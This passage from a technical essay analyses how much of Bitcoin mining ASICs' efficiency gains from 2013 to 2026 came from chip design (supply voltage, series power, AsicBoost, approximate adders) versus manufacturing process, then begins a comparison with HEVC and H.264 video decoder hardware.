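The design advantage was larger than 40%, because BitFury's older process should have put it well behind. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates energy per operation from capacitance times voltage squared, assuming that capacitance shrinks in proportion to the nominal node size and that each node runs at its usual supply voltage. On those assumptions, going from 55 to 28 nm should cut energy per operation by a factor of about 2.4. BitFury's 55 nm chip still used less energy per operation by a factor of 1.4, so its design was worth a factor of roughly 3.3.

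It is much less clear which part of BitFury's design made it succeed. Butterfly Labs' 65 nm chip was also full custom, yet it drew four to eight times the expected power. Rolled cores can't be essential either, since Intel chose unrolled ones in 2022. The losing chips were also rushed. *Bitcoin ASIC in Chips-to-$ Race* (Merritt, 2014) reports that CoinTerra designed its chip in eight months. HashFast and CoinTerra aimed for low cost per unit of hash rate, and they beat BitFury on that measure. Both put four dies on a shared base, which together drew several hundred watts. CoinTerra filed for bankruptcy in January 2015.

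Other companies did better at 28 nm. Bitmain, Spondoolies and Butterfly Labs aimed for about 700 J/TH, and BitFury later put its own 28 nm chip at 200 J/TH, according to CoinDesk's *BitFury Completes 16NM Bitcoin Mining ASIC Tape-Out*. Energy per hash therefore varied by a factor of more than five among chips from the same node. Supply voltage could explain most of that difference, and circuit design some of it.

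### Supply voltage

Slowing the clock without changing the voltage saves no energy per hash, because power and hash rate fall by the same proportion. Lowering the voltage saves energy per hash, but the clock must then run slower because transistors take longer to switch at low voltage.

ASICMiner's first chip ran at 330 MH/s on 1.05 volts and at 392 MH/s on 1.15 volts. The higher setting was 19% faster and, by the V² rule, used 20% more energy per hash. Near a chip's normal voltage, then, speed and energy per hash change by about the same percentage. At lower voltages, the same reduction in energy requires a much larger loss of speed.

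Khazraee's group, then at the University of California, San Diego, worked this out for a 28 nm chip. They laid out an unrolled core of 0.66 mm² and simulated complete servers around it. At 1.0 volt, the core runs at 830 MHz and draws about 1.3 watts, which works out to 1,590 J/TH. The fourth column below multiplies 1,590 J/TH by V², and the other figures come from their design or follow from it.

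| Voltage | Clock | Silicon per GH/s | Chip energy by the V² rule | Energy of whole server | Hardware cost per GH/s | Total cost per GH/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 V | 830 MHz | 0.8 mm² | 1,590 J/TH | – | – | – |
| 0.62 V | 465 MHz | 1.4 mm² | 611 J/TH | 788 J/TH | $0.83 | $4.06 |
| 0.49 V | 202 MHz | 3.3 mm² | 382 J/TH | 508 J/TH | $1.08 | $3.22 |
| 0.40 V | 70 MHz | 9.4 mm² | 254 J/TH | 368 J/TH | $2.49 | $4.24 |

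In the row for 0.49 volts, the square of the voltage is 0.24, so hashing takes 0.24 × 1,590, or 382 J/TH. The clock drops from 830 to 202 MHz, so the same hash rate takes 4.1 times as much silicon. The whole server uses more energy than its chips because the power supply and voltage converters together lose almost a fifth of the electricity, and the fans use some too.

Of the three voltages, 0.49 volts has the lowest total cost, which includes the hardware, the data centre, interest, and electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 0.62 volts the miner spends less on chips but more on power, and the reverse is true at 0.40 volts. At 0.49 volts, electricity makes up only 14% of the total, while the data centre makes up 38%. The data centre's cost rises with the number of watts it has to supply and cool, which gives designers another reason to use a low voltage.

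Cheap silicon also favors a lower voltage. If the servers cost a quarter as much, the 0.40-volt design would become the cheapest. Expensive or scarce chips favor a higher voltage, because the owner needs more hashes from each one. Owners can also adjust the voltage after buying the machine. They typically start high, when each hash earns the most, and lower the voltage as income per hash falls. Taylor estimates that this adds a few months to an old machine's useful life.

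Leakage limits how far designers can usefully lower the voltage. Transistors let a little current through even when they aren't switching, so the longer a hash takes, the more energy it loses. If the leakage current stayed the same, this loss would be proportional to V ÷ f, and a hash at 0.40 volts would lose 4.3 times as much energy to leakage as one at 0.62 volts. The simulations fit this pattern, with server energy 29% above the V² estimate at 0.62 volts and 45% above it at 0.40. At some still lower voltage, the added leakage would outweigh the saving from V², and the energy per hash would start to rise.

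Intel's 2022 chip ran its hashing circuits at 0.355 volts, while ASICMiner's ran at 1.05 volts. Switching energy scales with the square of voltage, so the lower voltage alone cut the energy per hash by a factor of 8.7. Part of that reduction came from newer processes. Khazraee and colleagues list a normal supply of 1.2 volts at 130 nm and 0.8 volts at 16 nm, which accounts for a factor of 2.25. Most of the rest came from designers who accepted slower transistors in exchange for lower energy. Under Fuchs and Wentzlaff's model, this part would count as specialization.

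Designers can't save as much energy again by lowering the voltage. Going from 0.355 to 0.30 volts would save at most 29%, before counting leakage, and would require much more silicon. A new process can make transistors fast enough to be useful at a slightly lower voltage, but that is an improvement in manufacturing rather than chip design.

The same arithmetic helps explain the spread in energy per hash among 28 nm chips. Lowering the voltage alone takes the San Diego core from 1,590 to 254 J/TH. Reaching BitFury's 200 J/TH would then require only a moderately better circuit.

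### Power delivery and cooling

Low voltage makes it harder to get power into the chip. A chip that uses 100 watts at 0.5 volts needs 200 amps. A server's power supply typically puts out 12 volts, so converters beside the chips have to step the voltage down. Taylor puts the converters at 20–40% of a mining server's cost. In the San Diego model, they also waste a tenth of the power passing through them.

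BitFury's 55 nm chip could do without them because its power pins could be connected in series with those of other chips, so that the same current flows through every chip and the supply voltage divides among the chips. Intel used this arrangement too. Each of its boards has 75 chips in 25 groups of three, and the groups share 8.875 volts, which gives 0.355 volts per group.

Most computers couldn't power their chips in series like this, because a chip with less work than its neighbours would draw less current and the voltages would drift apart. Mining chips all do the same work all the time, on data that looks random, so their currents match closely. Sending signals between chips at different voltages is also awkward, but mining chips exchange so little data that a slow serial link is enough.

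Intel credited the series connection with a 5% gain in efficiency. In the San Diego simulations, it cut energy per hash by 13% and total cost by 15%. Removing the converters is a one-time gain, and if they waste a tenth of the power, removing them can cut energy per hash by at most 10%. The simulated saving is slightly larger because the designers could also choose a new voltage.

Cooling is difficult because so much of a mining chip is active. At 1.0 volt, the San Diego core gives off 2 watts per square millimetre, so a 600 mm² chip full of such cores would produce 1,200 watts. *Goldstrike 1* (Barkatullah and Hanke, 2015) attributes the difficulty of powering and cooling CoinTerra's chip to this high power density. CoinTerra and HashFast used water cooling. BitFury later designed chips for data centres that immerse the hardware in liquid. Kampl (2014) covers two-phase immersion cooling,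 in which the liquid boils on the chips and carries the heat away as vapour.

Better cooling reduces the energy per hash only slightly, by saving the fans' electricity and reducing leakage in the transistors. In the San Diego server at 0.49 volts, eight fans of 7.5 watts each account for less than 2% of the power. The larger benefit is that an owner can run each chip faster. Intel's second mining chip reaches 580 GH/s in immersion-cooled systems, more than three times the speed of the first, according to Moyer's *Intel Blockscale Boosts Mining Profit*. The second chip is also more than twice as efficient, at 26 J/TH, so cooling doesn't explain the whole increase in speed.

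### Skipping rounds

The midstate reduces an attempt from three passes of SHA-256 to two. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (Courtois et al., 2013) uses further shortcuts to reduce it to about 1.89. The paper describes this as a 39% improvement over three passes, but most of that comes from the midstate. Going from 2 to 1.89 saves only 5.5%, or about seven of 128 rounds.

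Some of these rounds are easy to find. The nonce enters in the fourth round of the first pass, so the first three rounds are the same for every nonce and a miner can compute them in advance. At the end of the computation, a winning hash must have zeros in the word that comes from H. Words move one place per round, so the final H is the same as E three rounds earlier. The chip can check E then and skip the last three rounds for nearly every attempt.

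Intel's 2022 chip removed eight rounds, which made each hashing engine about 8% smaller. Courtois's group had saved about seven rounds nine years earlier.

### AsicBoost

A larger saving was still available in 2013. Timo Hanke, who had worked on CoinTerra's chip, published the method, AsicBoost, in 2016. It reuses the message schedule, the list of 64 words that the rounds take as input.

The schedule depends only on the chunk of data that goes into the pass, and the starting state plays no part in it. Only the last 16 bytes of the header fall in the second chunk: the last 4 bytes of the Merkle root, the timestamp, the target and the nonce. An ordinary miner changes the nonce and works out a new schedule for the second chunk at every attempt. AsicBoost spreads that work across several headers:

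1. The miner prepares several valid headers that differ in the first chunk but have the same last 4 bytes of the Merkle root, the same timestamp and the same target.
2. It hashes each first chunk once and stores the results, which gives a different midstate for each header.
3. It picks a nonce. The second chunk is now identical for all the headers, so the chip computes its message schedule once.
4. The chip runs the 64 rounds separately from each midstate, feeding all of them from the shared schedule.
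5. It completes the second hash for each header in the usual way, then moves on to the next nonce.

The miner can find matching headers by rearranging transactions until two Merkle roots end in the same 4 bytes. There are 4.3 billion possible endings, but any two roots may match, so 110,000 roots give a better than 75% chance of a pair. Finding four that match takes about 37 million roots. Lerner (2016), in *Making AsicBoost irrelevant*, points out that it is simpler to change some bits of the version field, which needs no search. The field is in the first chunk, so changing it gives a new midstate and leaves the second chunk alone.

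Hanke put the gain at about 20%, although the figure in Lerner's message is 10%. A rough count makes 20% plausible. The schedule of the first pass takes 144 of an attempt's 1,200 additions, or 12%. It also fills 64 of every 96 bytes of that pass's pipeline registers, or about a third of the registers in both passes. Sharing the schedule among four headers removes three-quarters of this, which saves 9% of all additions and 25% of all registers. A 20% gain in hashes per joule requires a 17% cut in energy per hash, which is midway between those two savings.

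The method saves half of the repeated schedule work with two headers, three-quarters with four and seven-eighths with eight, so adding more headers soon brings little further benefit. The second hash offers no similar saving because its input is the result of the first hash, which differs for every header.

Bitcoin's developers could also have removed the gain. In May 2016, Peter Todd proposed changing the header rules to make AsicBoost, which was under patent, useless. Lerner, who disclosed that he had a stake in AsicBoost, objected that chip companies already kept other improvements secret, and asked why this one should be treated differently. If he was right about the secrecy, outsiders can't easily tell whether the algorithm can still be optimized. In September 2015, he had told Courtois in a comment that the 2013 paper was missing a "huge optimization", probably AsicBoost, which became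 public only the following year.

### Accepting some wrong hashes

Lerner's 2015 post argued that designers could still improve mining chips without relying on Moore's law, because mining can tolerate errors. If a chip miscalculates a hash, the miner almost always loses only an attempt that would have failed anyway, and a separate check catches any false success.

Lerner proposed simplifying the adders. An adder that ignores any carry longer than 16 bits needs fewer gates, and it is nearly always right because carries rarely travel that far. He calculated that about 2.2% of attempts would go wrong, and guessed that the saved area would produce a net speed-up of about 5%. He also warned that some block headers might trigger the same error in every attempt, and that the network could get stuck on such a block if all miners used these chips. Designers can avoid this by keeping exact adders in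 the few rounds where it could happen.

Vilim and colleagues tested the idea in simulation and reported a 30% increase in profit. Half came from the simpler adders and half from running the clock so fast that the circuits occasionally failed to finish in time. Lerner's 2016 message lists approximate adders as a "30% improvement", but the 30% reported from the simulation was a gain in profit, not efficiency. The simpler adder made the core 7.5% faster and 2% smaller, but energy per clock cycle rose by 2%. Since nearly 2% of the hashes were also wrong, each correct hash took about 4% more energy.

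A designer could use the extra speed to lower the voltage. If speed traded for energy at the same rate as in ASICMiner's chip, this would recover about 8% and leave a net saving of around 4%. At the voltages in the San Diego study, where speed drops steeply as voltage falls, it would recover only about 3%, slightly less than the loss. Designers also can't push the approximation much further. When Vilim and colleagues shortened the carry limit from 16 bits to 8, practically every hash was wrong.

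## Bitcoin ASIC gains compared with process gains

### The 2019 result

To compare mining chips of different sizes, Fuchs and Wentzlaff used the hash rate per square millimetre of silicon, with data from datasheets and miners' forums. This measure rose 510-fold between the first 130 nm ASICs and the 16 nm chips of 2016. In their model, better transistors from newer manufacturing processes account for a 307-fold rise, so the specialization return, or the gain from chip design, was 510 ÷ 307, or 1.7. The paper's case study of mining hardware gives slightly different figures, with a rise of "almost 600×", a factor of about 300 from transistors, and a return of about 2. The return stayed flat over the last two years of the data.

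On the same measure, the best ASIC was about 600,000 times better than an AMD Athlon 64 CPU. Improvements after the first ASIC account for a factor of 600, nearly all of it from manufacturing, so the earlier moves from CPU to first ASIC account for a factor of about 1,000.

Hash rate per square millimetre is an awkward measure for mining because miners often use more silicon to save electricity. At 0.49 volts, the San Diego core delivers a quarter of the hash rate per square millimetre that it does at 1.0 volts, but it uses far less energy per hash. The model takes a chip's clock frequency as an input, which may correct for some of this difference.

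Fuchs and Wentzlaff also measured hashes per joule, and the return fell overall on that measure. It rose among the early 130 and 110 nm chips and again among the 28 and 16 nm chips, but dropped sharply between the two groups. They attribute the drop to mining companies moving from 110 to 28 nm in 15 months, so that the silicon improved faster than designers could learn to use it. The rushed 28 nm chips from HashFast and CoinTerra fit that explanation.

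A simpler estimate of the physical gain gives a return of about 4, whereas Fuchs and Wentzlaff found a decline. Under the rule that Khazraee's group used, energy per operation should fall by a factor of 18 from 130 to 16 nm, with a factor of 8.1 from smaller capacitance multiplied by 2.25 from lower voltage. It actually fell by a factor of 78, from ASICMiner's 7,600 J/TH to the 98 J/TH of Bitmain's 16 nm Antminer S9, and dividing 78 by 18 gives the return.

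Low voltage could explain that entire factor of 4 if the S9's chip ran at about 0.34 volts, close to the 0.355 volts that Intel used in 2022. Whether the energy return rose or fell before 2016 therefore depends on the model, and a rise may only mean that miners had learned to buy more silicon and run it slowly.

### Catching up with the foundries

When ASICMiner designed its 130 nm chip in 2012, foundries were already making 28 nm GPUs. Once mining companies could afford masks for newer processes, they could skip several nodes at a time, and each skip gave them years of manufacturing progress that other industries had already paid for.

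Foundries took more than a decade to get from 130 to 16 nm. If that reduced energy per operation 18-fold, they improved efficiency by at most about 25% a year. Mining chips moved through the same processes in three and a half years, so manufacturing alone would have made them 2.3 times as efficient each year. They actually became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. Early mining chips therefore improved much faster than the manufacturing processes did, even though most of their gains came from manufacturing.

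Mining chips could catch up with the newest process only once. TSMC's 16 nm process entered volume production in 2015 and the S9 was on sale by mid-2016, so the delay between a process entering production and miners using it had shrunk from more than ten years to about one. By 2023 the delay was gone. Samsung's first 3 nm chip with a new type of transistor was a part for a mining machine from the Chinese maker MicroBT, according to James in *TSMC Goes Big, Samsung Small at 3 nm*. The chip had none of the usual on-chip memory, which made it a cautious choice for trying out a new process.

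### The most efficient miner in 2026

MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware* lists more than 350 machines from 2013 to 2026. Some of its release dates are wrong. For example, it dates the S9 to 2017, but Bitcoin Wiki cites the product page from July 2016. Its headline claim of an 827,000-fold gain since ASICMiner's first USB miner is also a thousand times too high. That device made 336 million hashes a second on 2.5 watts, or 7,440 J/TH, but MiningBoard lists 7,440,000. The true gain is about 830-fold. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) lists the first ASIC miner of 2013 at 1,200 J/TH, which is too low and closer to the figure for the 28 nm machines from the end of that year.

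The most efficient machine on MiningBoard's list is Bitmain's water-cooled Antminer S23 XP Hyd, at about 9 J/TH. Hashrate Index's *Bitmain Antminer S23 XP Hyd* lists it at 600 TH/s and 5,340 watts, or 8.9 J/TH, with a release date of 28 August 2026. ASIC Miner Value's *Bitmain Antminer S23 XP Hyd (600Th/s)* lists the same performance but, like MiningBoard, an October release.

Those figures come from companies that track mining hardware. The makers' own figures are slightly higher. Bitmain's *Antminer S23 Hyd. Product Manual* (2025) gives 9.5 J/TH for the standard water-cooled S23, measured at the wall socket. A competitor, Bitdeer (2026), claims 9.45 J/TH for its SEALMINER A4 Ultra Hydro. So 8.9 J/TH is plausible as a small improvement on the standard S23, but 9.45 J/TH is the figure to use for a reader who trusts only makers' specifications.

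None of these sources gives the process node of the S23 chips, and Bitdeer mentions only "advanced process nodes". The most likely node for the S23 is 3 nm. A timeline from the hardware seller D-Central lists a rival machine with about 10 J/TH at 3 nm in 2025, and 2 nm as Bitmain's expected next step. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Unveils S23 Bitcoin Miner Touting 9.5 J/TH Efficiency* (2025) reports that Bitmain unveiled the S23 in May 2025. TSMC's 2 nm process entered volume production months later.

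The table lists the leading machines, mostly Bitmain's. The figures for the air-cooled S23 come from ASIC Miner Value's *Bitmain Antminer S23 (318Th/s)*, and those for the S21 XP are Bitmain's launch figures, reported in TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Launches S21XP with 13.5 J/TH in Bitcoin Mining Efficiency* (2024). The first two rows cover chips alone and come from Taylor's history.

| Released | Miner | Node | J/TH | Cooling | Source for J/TH |
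|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | ASICMiner chip | 130 nm | 7,600 | chip alone | Taylor |
| Mid-2013 | BitFury chip | 55 nm | 800 | chip alone | Taylor |
| December 2014 | Antminer S5 | 28 nm | 511 | air | Bitcoin Wiki |
| September 2015 | Antminer S7 | 28 nm | 250 | air | Bitcoin Wiki |
| Mid-2016 | Antminer S9 | 16 nm | 98 | air | Bitcoin Wiki |
| December 2018 | Antminer S15 | 7 nm | 57 | air | D-Central |
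| May 2020 | Antminer S19 Pro | 7 nm | 29.5 | air | D-Central |
| June 2021 | Antminer S19j Pro | 5 nm | 29.5 | air | D-Central |
| July 2022 | Antminer S19 XP | 5 nm | 21.5 | air | D-Central |
| June 2024 | Antminer S21 Pro | 5 nm | 15 | air | D-Central |
| October 2024 | Antminer S21 XP | not stated | 13.5 | air | TheEnergyMag |
| January 2026 | Antminer S23 | probably 3 nm | 11 | air | ASIC Miner Value |
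| January 2026 | Antminer S23 Hyd | probably 3 nm | 9.5 | water | Bitmain |
| May 2026 | SEALMINER A4 Ultra Hydro | not stated | 9.45 | water | Bitdeer |
| August–October 2026 | Antminer S23 XP Hyd | probably 3 nm | 8.9 | water | Hashrate Index |

### Dividing the gain since 2016

From the S9 to the S23 XP Hyd, energy per hash fell from 98 to 8.9 J/TH, an 11-fold gain. The S9 was air-cooled, so the air-cooled S23 is a fairer comparison. It uses 11 J/TH, an 8.9-fold gain.

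TSMC's stated power savings from 16 to 7, 5 and then 3 nm compound to a factor of 4.5 to 6.2. Dividing the 8.9-fold gain by that factor leaves a specialization return of 1.4 to 2.0 over nearly ten years. Most of the gain therefore came from manufacturing, and the rest from design and operating choices. If the S23's chip is made on a 5 nm process instead, the return would be 2.2 to 2.8.

Going through the record step by step shows when the return rose:

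| Step | J/TH | Actual gain | Gain from TSMC's figures | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm S9 to first 7 nm machine (S15) | 98 → 57 | 1.7 | 2.2–2.9 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Within 7 nm, to the S19 Pro | 57 → 29.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| To Bitmain's first 5 nm chip (S19j Pro) | 29.5 → 29.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Within 5 nm, to the S21 Pro | 29.5 → 15 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| To the S23, if it is on 3 nm | 15 → 11 | 1.4 | 1.4–1.5 | 0.9–1.0 |

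The first chip on each new node gained less than the foundry's figures implied, and later chips on the same node made up for it. Fuchs and Wentzlaff saw the same pattern in GPUs. The first 5 nm chip saved no energy, and D-Central describes it as a "node shrink" in the "same efficiency tier". Bitmain may have used the new node to make hashing cheaper, by using smaller dies and running them harder, but this is a guess because the die sizes aren't available.

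Energy per hash nearly halved among 7 nm chips and nearly halved again among 5 nm chips. These same-node comparisons are the best evidence that miners still had room to improve in 2016. They don't completely separate design gains from process gains, because the foundry was also refining its processes, and D-Central labels the later 5 nm chips "enhanced", "advanced" and "cutting-edge". But TSMC's 11% performance gain for one such refinement is small compared with a halving.

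AsicBoost, lower voltage and circuit changes could explain the remaining factor of 1.4 to 2.0. AsicBoost could account for a factor of up to 1.2 if the S9's rating excludes it and the S23's includes it. That would leave 1.2 to 1.6 for voltage and circuits. Running the chips at 9–22% lower voltage than the new process alone required would account for all of that 1.2 to 1.6.

Connecting the chips in series can't have contributed to the gain, because the S9's chips were already connected that way. D-Central lists them in 21 voltage domains of three chips each, almost the same layout that Intel used six years later.

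Bitmain also appears to have done more than lower the voltage. From its first 7 nm chip to its second, energy per hash fell by a fifth while each chip's hash rate rose from about 111 to 166 GH/s. The same silicon at a lower voltage would have slowed down. Either the circuits got better or the die got bigger, but D-Central doesn't list die sizes, so its data don't show which.

The effect of water cooling is also hard to determine. Bitmain's air-cooled S23 uses 11 J/TH, 16% more than the water-cooled version's 9.5. The air-cooled S21 XP uses 13.5 J/TH, about 12% more than the water-cooled version's 12. Bitdeer's machines show no such difference. Bitdeer's *SEALMINER A4* gives 10.9 J/TH for the A4 Pro with either air or water cooling, and Bitdeer (2025) gives 14.9 for both versions of the earlier A2 Pro.

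Bitdeer's two water-cooled A4 models, by contrast, differ by 15%. Makers evidently use their water-cooled models to offer different voltage settings or better chips, so Bitmain's 12–16% is an upper limit on the gain from cooling itself. Even that figure may overstate the gain, because the rated power may exclude the pumps and radiators, which usually stand outside the machine.

### Yearly rates before and after 2016

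Between January 2013 and mid-2016, the leading miners became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. From then until 2026, their efficiency rose by about 26% a year, whether the endpoint is the air-cooled S23 or the S23 XP Hyd. By TSMC's figures, process improvements account for gains of 17–21% a year from mid-2016 to the S23's release, so miners improved only slightly faster than the process used to make them.

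Efficiency gains also slowed within that decade. Efficiency rose by 37% a year from the S9 to the S19 Pro in May 2020, then by 19% a year from the S19 Pro to the air-cooled S23. Process gains slowed too, from 23–32% a year to 13–15%. That slowdown explains between half and all of the drop in efficiency growth, depending on which of TSMC's figures for 7 nm is right.

The return grew by 4–11% a year in the first period and 4–5% in the second. Design improvements may therefore have slowed as well, but the data are also consistent with a steady rate. Miners have not clearly reached a plateau in energy per hash, defined here as three generations of flat or falling returns, but they are close enough that their progress depends mainly on process improvements from TSMC and Samsung.

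### Fewer competitors

Perhaps miners improved more slowly because fewer companies were trying. Of the 2013 brands that MiningBoard names, only Canaan's Avalon still sells machines. Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines* quotes a description of Bitmain and MicroBT as the two dominant makers, both private and "very opaque". With so few rivals, they might see little reason to improve their machines quickly.

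The timing of the gains doesn't fit well with competition as the cause. MiningBoard lists machines from twelve brands in 2018, more than enough for lively competition. Yet in the two years after the S9, before Bitmain moved to 7 nm, the best listed machine improved only from 98 to 79 J/TH, or about 11% a year. Progress sped up when 7 nm arrived, and Bitmain had reached 57 J/TH by the end of 2018.

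If Bitmain had been holding back efficiency gains, a determined newcomer should have been able to beat it by a wide margin. Bitdeer went from 14.9 J/TH in March 2025 to 9.45 in April 2026, only matching Bitmain's 9.5. D-Central's *The Next Generation of Bitcoin Mining Hardware* lists the next machine from another newcomer, Auradine, at 9.8. These three figures are within 4% of one another, whereas energy per hash varied more than fivefold among the 28 nm chips of 2013–2015.

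That convergence suggests the makers face the same limit. It could also mean that each aims to match the market leader and then stops, since a buyer has no reason to pay for much more. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the makers keep voltage and die size secret.

### Weaker demand

Demand for mining machines collapsed in 2026. The reward for mining a block had halved to 3.125 bitcoins in April 2024, and by the end of July 2026 a bitcoin was worth about $63,100, nearly 50% below its record of October 2025. ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that the network's hash rate fell about 12% from its peak in late 2025, to 868 million TH/s. Canaan's quarterly sales of mining equipment fell by 96% and its total revenue by 90%, according to Observatorio Blockchain's *Bitcoin sostiene a Canaan ante el hundimiento de las ventas de equipos* (2026).

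Mining companies had found a better use for their electricity in AI data centres, which need the large grid connections that mining sites already had. The miner Hut 8 had signed AI contracts worth $26.6 billion by the summer. 金融界's *Cipher Mining(CIFR.US)Q3电话会* (2026) reports that Cipher Mining extended the lease of a single site from 10 to 20 years, which raised its contracted revenue to about $9.1 billion. Cipher's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $27 million.

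This slump came too late to explain why gains had slowed since 2020. Even the machines released in 2026 were mostly designed before it. Bitmain published the S23's specifications in May 2025, when bitcoin was still heading for its record. TheEnergyMag described demand for hash rate as already declining at that launch, but the chip's design must have been finished or nearly finished by then.

Low income also makes efficiency more valuable to anyone who still mines. Miners quote income per PH/s, which is 1,000 TH/s. Each J/TH a machine uses adds one kilowatt of power per PH/s, which costs $1.44 a day at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. In late July, one PH/s earned about $32 a day, so a machine had to use less than about 22 J/TH to cover its electricity. The S19 Pro of 2020, at 29.5 J/TH, lost money. After electricity, the S21 Pro, at 15 J/TH, made $10 a day per PH/s, and the S23 XP Hyd would have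 made $19, nearly twice as much. If one PH/s had earned $100 a day, the S23 XP Hyd would have made only 11% more than the S21 Pro.

Each buyer has more reason to want an efficient machine, but the makers have far fewer buyers to pay for designing one. Having fewer buyers could slow the next generation, because new masks are expensive. Miners also now compete for advanced silicon with AI companies that can pay more.

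D-Central expects Bitmain's first 2 nm machines to use about 5 to 7 J/TH. By TSMC's figures, the move to 2 nm alone would cut the S23 XP Hyd's energy use from 8.9 J/TH to between 6.2 and 6.7. A machine at 5 J/TH would therefore mean that designers had improved efficiency by at least another quarter. If no such machine appears, the collapse in sales would be as plausible an explanation as a lack of design ideas.

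## How video decoders specialized and what they gained

A mining chip repeats one calculation on a few dozen bytes, while a video decoder performs several different calculations on every block of a picture. This gave decoder designers more parts to improve, but they also had to manage memory, because most of the calculations need pixels from elsewhere in the picture or from earlier frames.

Phones and televisions receive video in compressed form. A codec is a standard for compressing and decompressing it, such as H.264 (2003) or its successor, HEVC (2013). The encoder predicts each block of pixels from pixels it has already sent. It then sends a short description of the prediction, along with the residual, which is the difference between the prediction and the real block. The decoder makes the same prediction and adds the residual.

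### One block through the decoder

In *Decoder Hardware Architecture for HEVC* (2014), Tikekar, Huang and colleagues describe a 40 nm chip they built to decode 4K video (3,840 × 2,160 pixels) at 30 frames a second, or 249 million pixels a second. Each block of pixels goes through four stages.

**Entropy decoding** recovers a block's values from a string of bits in which common values take less space than rare ones. HEVC's method, CABAC, decodes one binary symbol at a time, using an estimate of how likely that symbol is to be a 1. It updates that estimate after most symbols, and decoding the next symbol may depend on the update, so this stage is serial. A circuit can work several symbols ahead by computing every possible outcome and discarding the wrong ones, but the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of symbols. The circuit is a small arithmetic unit with a table of probabilities.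 A detailed block takes longer to decode than a plain one, so designers put a buffer after this stage to keep the later stages busy.

The **inverse transform** turns the recovered numbers, which describe the residual as a mixture of patterns, into pixels. The decoder multiplies them by a fixed matrix, first along the columns and then along the rows. For the largest blocks, 32 by 32, this takes 64 multiplications per number if done directly. The columns don't depend on one another, so the decoder can process many at once. The matrix never changes, so designers can replace general multipliers with smaller circuits that multiply by a single constant. One 16 by 16 part of the matrix has 256 entries but only 15 different values, ignoring signs. Exploiting this repetition made the circuit for that part 26% smaller.

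The decoder predicts some blocks from the pixels above and to the left in the same frame, either by extending those pixels in one of 33 directions or by applying one of two simpler rules. It must finish each block, including adding the residual, before it can use that block to predict the next one. Designers therefore cannot overlap these steps as they do in a mining pipeline.

The decoder predicts other blocks from earlier frames. A motion vector gives the position of a similar block to the nearest quarter of a pixel, and the decoder calculates the values between pixels with a filter that spans eight pixels. It can filter many pixels in parallel, but it has to fetch the data from memory. To predict a 16 by 16 block, which has 256 pixels, it needs a region of 23 by 23, or 529 pixels.

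Loop filtering, the last stage, smooths the visible edges between blocks. In HEVC these edges lie at least eight pixels apart and the filter changes at most three pixels on each side, so filtering one edge doesn't affect another and the chip can filter many at once. The chip can't finish the bottom rows of a block until the block below is ready. For 4K video, the pixels in those rows take up about 23 kilobytes.

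A miner can double its throughput with a second copy of the hashing circuit because no nonce depends on another, but a decoder can't do the same because blocks in a frame depend on their neighbours. HEVC lets an encoder divide a frame into parts that several circuits can decode at once, but a decoder also has to handle video from encoders that don't use this option.

### Memory traffic

A Bitcoin hash in progress takes up 96 bytes. The HEVC chip has 124 kilobytes of memory on board, but its designers planned for six stored 4K frames, which take up about 75 megabytes. The frames therefore have to go into DRAM, the main memory on separate chips.

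That memory uses more power than the decoder. In *A 249Mpixel/s HEVC Video-Decoder Chip for Quad Full HD Applications*, Huang, Tikekar and colleagues report 76 milliwatts for the same chip and an estimated 219 milliwatts for its DRAM. The DRAM would use another 122 milliwatts without the cache they designed. The cache keeps recently fetched pixels on the chip because neighbouring blocks often need the same ones. This cuts memory traffic for motion prediction by two-thirds.

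Even on the chip, much of the power goes to handling data. In simulations by Tikekar's group, the cache, buffers and memory interface use about 40% of the chip's power, prediction uses 23% and the inverse transform uses 17%. Entropy decoding and loop filtering use only 3% each, but the chip followed a draft of HEVC that had a simpler entropy code and one fewer filter than the final standard.

### Why phones and televisions adopted decoders

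According to *A 0.7-V 1.8-mW H.264/AVC 720p Video Decoder* (Sze, Finchelstein and colleagues, 2009), H.264 needs half as much data as the older MPEG-2 standard but about four times as much decoding work. A phone has to do that work on battery power, with 33 milliseconds for each frame at 30 frames a second. A television has mains power but more pixels to decode. For both, makers could design circuits around a published standard that would stay the same for years, and they could spread the design cost over the several hundred million portable video devices they were already selling each year.

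The main programmable alternative to a hardwired decoder in phones was a digital signal processor, which suits audio and video work in general. *Mobile video*, in Dr. Dobb's, points out that such processors do less in parallel and need extra memory for intermediate results and program code.

A decoder also gains nothing by finishing a frame early, so designers can trade all of its spare speed for a lower voltage, as mining companies did. Sze's group added extra edge filters and a second motion-prediction circuit so that each frame took fewer clock cycles. The 65 nm chip could then run slowly enough to work at 0.7 volts, and it decoded 720p video (1,280 × 720 pixels) on 1.8 milliwatts. MediaTek's *4K HEVC Implementation* describes a commercial decoder that applies the same idea, using two cores to play 4K video at 60 frames a second with a 350 MHz clock instead of a 1 GHz one.

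### From processor to encoder, step by step

The best-known measurement of what specialization gains in video is now dated, and it concerns encoding, which takes much more computation than decoding because the encoder has to search for good predictions. In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2010) started with four simple processor cores running an H.264 encoder for 720p video. They then changed the cores in stages and simulated the energy per frame, using a published ASIC as the target.

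At the start, the processors used about 500 times as much energy as the ASIC, as did an Intel Pentium 4 running carefully optimized software. Arithmetic took only about a twentieth of the processors' energy, so eliminating everything else would have cut energy use by a factor of about 20. To match the ASIC, the arithmetic also had to use less energy. Video mostly uses numbers of 8 to 16 bits, and a processor's arithmetic units are built for larger ones.

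In the first stage, the group added features that would help many programs. Vector instructions handled up to 18 small numbers at once, the cores issued two or three operations per cycle, and single instructions replaced some common sequences of operations. In the second stage, the group designed operations for H.264 alone and built storage to suit them.

The search for matching blocks, for example, compares a block with many positions in an earlier frame, adding up the pixel differences each time. The vector version made 16 comparisons per cycle and used many extra instructions to shift pixels into place. The custom version made 256 per cycle. It held the pixels in a register array that could shift the whole image by one position in a single cycle, so most pixels did not have to be fetched again.

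The figures in this table come from the revised version that Hameed and colleagues published in 2011.

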